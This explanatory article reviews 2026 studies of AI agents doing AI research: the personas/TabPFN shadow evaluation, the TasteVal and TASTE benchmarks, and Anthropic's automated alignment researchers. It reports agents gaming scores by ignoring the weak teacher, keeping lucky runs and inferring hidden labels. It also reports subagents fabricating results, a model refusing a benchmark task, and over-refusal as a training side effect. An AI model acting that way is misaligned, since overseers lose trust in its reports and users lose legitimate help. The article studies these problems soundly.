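Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start subagents. Each had internet access, $3,000 of model credits and separate GPU credits, and had six days to work, including a 24-hour extension. One subagent acted as a conference referee and saw only the finished PDF, and three outside AI tools also offered reviews. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

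### The grades

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper. A 4 on the overall scale is a borderline accept.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
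| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The personas agent picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. Africa called this potentially circular, because the agent had trained the models on text full of such words. The agent's own comparison also showed that changing the weights worked no better than the existing method of steering a model's internal activity while it runs, and Africa could not see what problem the new method solved.

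The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals it tried don't work, but called the generalization "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent instead used an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect alarm gets 1.

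Africa did find one result notable. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the personas agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not. Even this result is shaky. Africa suspected that the agent failed to produce bad behavior largely because its datasets were small.

### Engineering without help

The agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments over hundreds of GPU hours and compiled complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected at least one agent to get stuck in a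 loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but no agent did.

The same group had seen similar competence in an earlier test, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) puts the total cost at about $1,000, of which only $25 went to development, which took 45 minutes.

The agents were also careful in ways that would not raise a benchmark score. The personas agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method, and the result overturned the agent's headline claim. When a replication seemed to reverse its main finding, the TabPFN agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

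Earlier comparisons between scorable and unscorable work used different tasks for each, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Here the same agent did both kinds of work in the same project, and it got the experiments to run but couldn't answer the research question.

### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to five problems, starting with poor judgment about what publishable research requires. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and evaluate three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from one method, so it dropped the others. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets to decide which ideas to abandon. They also started with their most ambitious ideas and rejected them after hasty tests, which left them with the weakest.

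The agents were uncreative when reviewers found fault with their work. The TabPFN agent's own referee pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing could work, the same flaw Nguyen later found. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

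The lack of a score may not be the only reason agents do badly on open-ended work. These agents had a substitute score and could revise and resubmit as often as they liked, much as on RE-Bench. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their referee never recommended acceptance. It listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as rewards to train systems on open-ended research, as they already can on checkable tasks. But the referee saw only bad papers, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

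The agents also failed to recover from dead ends. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. Instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. It could have started a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way. The test may have encouraged the negative paper, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had no answer.

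The agents' poor awareness of their resources made this worse. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee rejected the paper again.

The agents lost track of instructions as the days passed. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues had given each agent one prepaid review from the strongest outside tool, and one agent never used it.

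### How much two rejections show

The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would earn a weak accept or better. If that forecast were exactly right for each paper, both agents would fail together about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). An agent that could answer 70% of such questions would fail at both 9% of the time. The two rejections therefore barely narrow the range for u, the success rate on unscorable work in the earlier formula. The grades are more informative than the verdicts because both papers fell well short of a borderline accept.

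Africa and Nguyen had coauthored the study and knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had a preferred answer to the question. Africa commented that the personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but marked the comment as one to leave out of a formal review. The agent could not have known that point, because nobody had told it. However, the graders' main objections don't depend on their own methods. The AI referee, which had never seen the original papers, also criticized the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failures to a general claim.

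A bigger gap in the design is that no human work was graded in the same way. The maintainers in METR's code study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes. Nobody knows what grade Africa or Nguyen would give the work of a good researcher who had only six days.

The people running the study also had expectations. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the project, acknowledge that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement by AI systems is unlikely soon. They recruited collaborators who disagreed, and would like future teams to include outright opponents. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first conclusions.

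#### The software around the model

OpenClaw may have held the model back. A bug in the software forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset the TabPFN session 14 times and the personas session five times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report, includes a criticism from Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, who thinks software with tighter constraints would easily fix some of the failures.

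That is probably true of the simplest ones, since a short script can reject a ten-page PDF. Kirgis and colleagues tested part of the idea by repeating the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. If the agent stopped early, a loop gave it a new review and restarted it. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

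The GPT-5.6 Sol agent found a dataset with a real shift, an improvement on the mostly artificial ones in the first run. Otherwise, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures, including experiments too small to support a conclusion. They report no grades from the original authors for this run, so the run supports their account of the failures but not the scores.

### Newer models

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models. Even in the summer, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned further runs with Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and MINT Lab said the team intended to publish a new evaluation every month or two. As of early December 2026, no shadow evaluation of a newer model seems to have been published.

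The closest later test is the set of 15 follow-up problems from Lee and colleagues, mostly in natural science. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. The instructions included all the scientists' conditions, and the agents had no time limit. No paper passed, but missing one condition was enough to fail, so the result doesn't show how close the best papers came. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work leniently, backtracked too little and narrowed their own tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues had also found.

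Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had misrepresented its results in the final papers, but all 15 of its papers in Lee and colleagues' study failed the integrity check. A stricter standard may partly explain the difference, because a paper also fails that check if its text doesn't match its code. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra was also the grader and may have been lenient with its own papers.

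*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also let agents choose the research question. Two AI models reviewed five of the resulting papers and rated them at about workshop level. Their average marks out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. Human experts might have been harsher, as they were with the personas and TabPFN papers.

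*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with similar results. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote papers and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the experiments used small language models so that agents could check every result by running code, which made errors much easier to find than in most research.

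## Turning research judgment into a test: TasteVal and TASTE

Both agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed poor judgment, but two graded papers are too few to show how judgment differs between models or changes over time. Two benchmarks from 2026 are meant to measure judgment separately from engineering. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has a model design experiments and scores the model by how well the experiments turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows models pairs of research proposals and checks whether they prefer the same proposal as an experienced researcher. The best model beat the human experts on TasteVal, but almost every model scored close to chance on TASTE.

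### Designing experiments for another agent to run

Jaffe and Sherburn divide research judgment, which they call research taste, into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal tests only the last two. The model under test can't run experiments itself, so it describes each one in words, and a fixed coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 implements it and reports the measurements. If a description leaves out important decisions, the agent returns it to the model. A monitor rejects any report that suggests what to try next. Human experts direct the same coding agent, so programming skill should have little effect on the comparison.

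The eight tasks are secret, which keeps solutions out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In that task, the model under test gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the small model's average loss, with the nine languages weighted equally. But the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so an even split would repeat the Zulu text more than four times. A researcher has to decide whether that is too much repetition, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which of these questions to test with an experiment.

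Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. After each scored experiment, the researcher sees the result on a validation set. The final score comes from hidden test data.

### Measuring judgment by the computing it saves

A researcher who picks better experiments needs less computing to reach a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore define

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours, to reach the same score.

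Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. The weaker run is counted as taking all 40 hours, and the stronger run as taking only the hours it needed to first reach that score. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends at a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers over six runs per task, and then over tasks. Comparison with the experts can't separate models that are all far above or far below them, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results to the expert scale.

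The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for both gives a similar figure, 2.25. The comparison favors people in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt with the average of six model runs. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. These results are hard to reconcile with the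 view that models can only carry out experiments that people have designed.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration, and Opus 5.5's were only 1.14 times the experts'. Both trends are possible because late gains take a lot of computing. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.9 after 20 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.9 has an efficiency multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher score doubles the measured efficiency. The three-month doubling therefore matters most to a company that is short of computing, and is less informative about how good the final results are.

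### A given question and a given score

Every TasteVal task specifies what to improve and how to measure it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation set on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often chose public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

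Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts always had the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. Still, this is a better controlled test of the effect of supplying a score than comparing different tasks, because the underlying problems stayed the same.

Even in this version, the model didn't have to decide whether the problem was worth solving. That omission matters for forecasts based on the trend. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research might speed up. This raised that model's estimate of the chance that better research judgment alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, from 51% to 88%. They call the result a naive extrapolation. The calculation assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as the skills TasteVal measures,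 and TasteVal provides no evidence for that.

Experts were still better at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined known methods. An expert with a clear target and 40 GPU hours may have little reason to try anything riskier.

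### How TASTE turns opinions into answers

TASTE tests an earlier decision, which project to start. It uses proposals for empirical AI safety research that nobody has carried out, so there are no results to score.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals, and after several rounds of filtering, three remained for each of 45 questions. One proposal would measure whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after seeing records of its own earlier interactions with that system.

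Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Afterward, a researcher's strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, while less confident preferences still matched at about the rate of chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

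Other researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, which often had different judges, so the estimate may compare scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A perfect judge would not score 100% on this test, because some of the answers are probably wrong. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability r and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². Agreement of 77% implies that r is about 0.87, so a judge who was always right would score about 87%. The researchers' first opinions agreed 53% of the time, which implies that r is about 0.62. Those opinions may therefore have been better than guesses, even though they agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. But if researchers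 share mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often than the formula predicts, and these estimates of r will be too high.

### Nineteen models near chance

The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested averaged 52%, with scores ranging from 41% to 60% and Claude Fable 5 at the top. Guessing on 92 pairs would give scores with a standard deviation of about five points, and the models' scores vary by about that much, so their ranking could be mostly luck. The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

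Some of the errors arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs of proposals for different questions but only 31% of pairs for the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 such pairs. Better prompts or training might correct this without giving a model a deeper understanding of research.

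Readers raised two further objections in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*. The first was that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers, but the models had not. The second was that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. One of TASTE's creators accepted, in reply to the first, that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

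### What the search for agreement removes

Most benchmark builders leave out work that has no score. Baig and colleagues started with such work, then kept the part on which people's opinions were most consistent. They set requirements for confidence and score gap because these raised agreement. Of 285 comparisons of researchers' revised preferences between proposals for the same question, only 18 met the requirements. Some disputes remained, since the other researchers mostly disagreed with the chosen answer on 16 of the 92 pairs.

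Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements between researchers in the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can clear up both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

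Disagreements of those last two kinds are common in a pre-paradigmatic field such as alignment research. Advice would also be most valuable there, because someone choosing between two projects hardly needs a model's help when every adviser prefers the same one. A model could match the experts on TASTE by learning which proposals most of them like, and still give no useful advice on the disputed ones.

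Unusual proposals were also less likely to reach the researchers. During filtering, a language model rated how closely each proposal resembled the human-written ones, and Baig and colleagues used this rating as a rough measure of quality. They thought the filtering improved the proposals but made them less novel. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers. On proposals for the same question, that researcher's confident preferences matched other people's only 62% of the time.

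### The same models on both tests

In the LessWrong discussion, the same creator of TASTE distinguishes judgment in research with clear measures of success from judgment in research without them, and expects developers to improve the first kind by default. It is uncertain whether that also improves the second kind. Several models have scores on both tests, which provide some evidence.

| | TasteVal compute multiplier | TASTE accuracy |
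|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
| Human experts | 1.00 | 77% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, efficiency on TasteVal rose almost elevenfold, but accuracy on TASTE didn't rise at all. TASTE is so small that it could have missed a real improvement of ten points, though probably not a rise from chance to the experts' level. I think this is the best available sign that judgment in scorable research can improve a great deal without judgment elsewhere improving much. It isn't conclusive, because the tests differ in other ways too. In TASTE, models choose between finished proposals instead of designing experiments, and they can't learn from results as they can many times during a TasteVal run.

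### Outcomes, agreement and later reception

An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), measured quality by citations. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all from early 2024, by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's idea and chose between pairs of papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, although their training data probably included later work that cited these papers.

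Mahajan and colleagues doubt that citations measure judgment well. A paper may attract citations because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power. Every paper in the set had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test couldn't show whether a model can recognize an idea that will fail. No people took the test, so the low scores may only mean that citations are hard to predict.

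*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores research proposals against later publications instead of citations. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature up to 2025, and the benchmark compares these proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. The method counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a miss.

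Citations and publications are easy to collect, but they take a year or more to appear and partly reflect fashion. Expert opinion is available before anyone has done the work, but a model scored against it gets no credit for judging better than the experts. Experimental results make it possible to give that credit, which is how TasteVal could show a model ahead of people, but someone has to pay for the experiments and decide what to measure.

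Experiments could settle some of the disputes that TASTE mostly leaves out, such as the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' expectations on a small scale by having them predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in each run. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows. Models improved more slowly than on the main test, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030. Better predictions would not resolve the 21% of disagreements in which researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

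## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and the problems they were given

The researchers who judged TASTE's proposals often disagreed about which safety projects were worth starting. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program chose the alignment problems themselves, picking ones with a numerical score. Claude agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, then looked for methods that raised the score. The agents beat the human baseline in both studies.

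### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small imitation of this situation called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak language model, the teacher, labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the student better than the teacher. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main dataset, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies was better.

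The score is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, and "strong ceiling" is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. The research group EleutherAI points out in its work on the problem that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0.

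Wen and colleagues could compute this score because they had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. In the real problem, people couldn't judge the system's work, so nobody would have such labels. The ceiling would then be unknown, and no program could calculate how close a method came to it.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score, 0.23, served as the human baseline. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the invented example above, an increase from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

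The agents had some advantages over the two people, who tuned existing methods. The agents started with the people's code and could try anything. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time, so their score of 0.97 partly reflects picking whatever did best on that test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

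Still, the agents did more than find lucky settings. One method checked whether each of the teacher's labels matched the labels of similar examples, with similarity measured by the student's internal representations. It combined this check with three other signals, kept the best half of the examples and trained the student only on those. Wen and colleagues describe the idea as alien. The method scored 0.75.

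People also influenced the search by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. In preliminary trials, the agents did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas for them in advance.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for this problem, but as with best-of-k on RE-Bench, it works only if something can reliably pick out the good ideas. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. That was one of the judgment tasks in METR's November update, and METR's researchers rated the newest models as borderline at it.

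### Other data, a production model and gaming

The agents had developed their methods on chat data, so Wen and colleagues tried two of them on math and coding problems, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on math but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on math but made coding results worse. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

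Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, a difference small enough to be noise. They suspect the trial itself was the reason, because they tested only one idea and used a very simple way of eliciting the model's preferences between replies. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were developed on.

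Some agents gamed the score. On the math data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others kept training runs that scored well by chance or worked out hidden labels from changes in the score. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it found.

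Testing on different data, the usual way to expose such shortcuts, often failed here. Methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the separate, harder questions meant to check whether they generalized. So although all three datasets had an exact score, Wen and colleagues let the agents develop methods only on the chat data, which was harder to game.

### Training out ten known failures

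In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical job. For each of ten well-known alignment failures, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behavior out of a small open model.

Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each member of the team then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours. The agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. All five agents could see the results and the code.

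For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is higher when improvement is spread evenly across the benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

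The table gives the results from another version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The human column shows the best proposal that passed a check on general ability.

| Failure | Behavior that lowers the score | Gap closed by agents | Gap closed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | 0% |
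| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No proposals |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 0% |
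| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | No proposals |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | No proposals |
| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with a user | 26% | 12% |

Chen and colleagues chose models with plenty of room to improve. A benchmark qualified only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, and for each failure they picked the model with the largest gap. This selection makes sense when searching for fixes, but a model that already behaved fairly well might have gained much less.

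### What the human proposals were up against

The human proposals came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. On average the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours.

The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals, which was a large disadvantage under this scoring rule. All nine of their proposals on reward hacking and social bias scored zero. An agent whose method scored zero could see which benchmark it had failed and try again, often more than a hundred times, and Chen and colleagues reported the best attempt from each team of agents. Partly for this reason, they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

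Two further results suggest that the agents' lead came more from feedback than from better ideas. On deception, the best human proposal and the winning method used the same basic approach of training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. Agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In TasteVal, the human experts could learn from results, and Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, was slightly less efficient than the best expert.

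Even so, the agents are cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting GPUs. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so a single eight-hour proposal cost $1,200. If a failure has good benchmarks and a fix takes half an hour to test, there seems to be little reason for a person to do the searching.

### Whether the fixes held up elsewhere

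Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leaderboard's top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then used Petri to audit models trained with the chosen methods. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model rates the target's worst behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the cleanest of the tests because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods.

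The audit ratings improved much more on some problems than on others. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect score of 1, and the benchmark gap closed by a similar 79%. On deception, the rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the benchmark gap closed by 82%. The audit and the benchmarks measure different things, so the percentages needn't match, but anyone who saw only the deception benchmarks would have expected a much safer model.

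A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. Much of the later search therefore raised the benchmark score without making the model measurably more honest in new situations. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or just become smaller.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but closed 2% on a second benchmark and worsened results on a third. The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that the main study kept hidden, so it would have looked like a general fix if that had been the only other test.

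Chen and colleagues reran two searches with a rule that a model had to judge each method sufficiently surprising, and the benchmark scores again failed to predict which winning method would do better in the audit. On power seeking, the new winner closed 41% of the gap, the same as the original winner, but was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the new winner scored higher than the original on the benchmark but did worse in the audit.

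### The cost to general ability

A model that refuses everything will never help with a harmful request, so a safety score needs to be paired with a test of usefulness. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's.

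With 200 or 300 questions per test, this rule detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the winning method for reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics. Anthropic's summary of the study says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. The check rules out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues say, and one version of their paper claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

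The researchers used stricter checks when they had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once in two larger open models. On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48% but failed the checks because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Such over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. The researchers had expected it and added a check for it in advance, but the checks would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

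Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of this model's gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 training examples it had created. The released model closed 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but Petri was both the target of the search and the final test, so a different audit might have shown a wider gap between the two models.

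### Why the researchers chose problems with a score

Wen and colleagues call problems like theirs "outcome-gradable" and argue for automating them first because alignment has more promising directions than researchers. Automating well-specified problems would free people for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment more. This argument holds even if agents never learn to do the vaguer work. Anthropic says that it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

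Chen and colleagues give three reasons for their choice. First, many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, and scores on these can stand in for real progress. Second, human time is the bottleneck, because someone has to propose each fix, run it and check that it generalizes without harming the model's abilities. Third, they argue that automation is comparatively safe here because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. They contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgment can let an agent's errors through, as Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

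Their examples of harder problems are scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't reliably check, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it actually knows. The spring study imitated scalable oversight. Wen and colleagues made the problem scorable by having a small model play the human supervisor and by keeping the correct answers. A high score shows that a method works in that imitation, but not how closely a weak model's mistakes resemble those people would make when supervising a system more capable than themselves.

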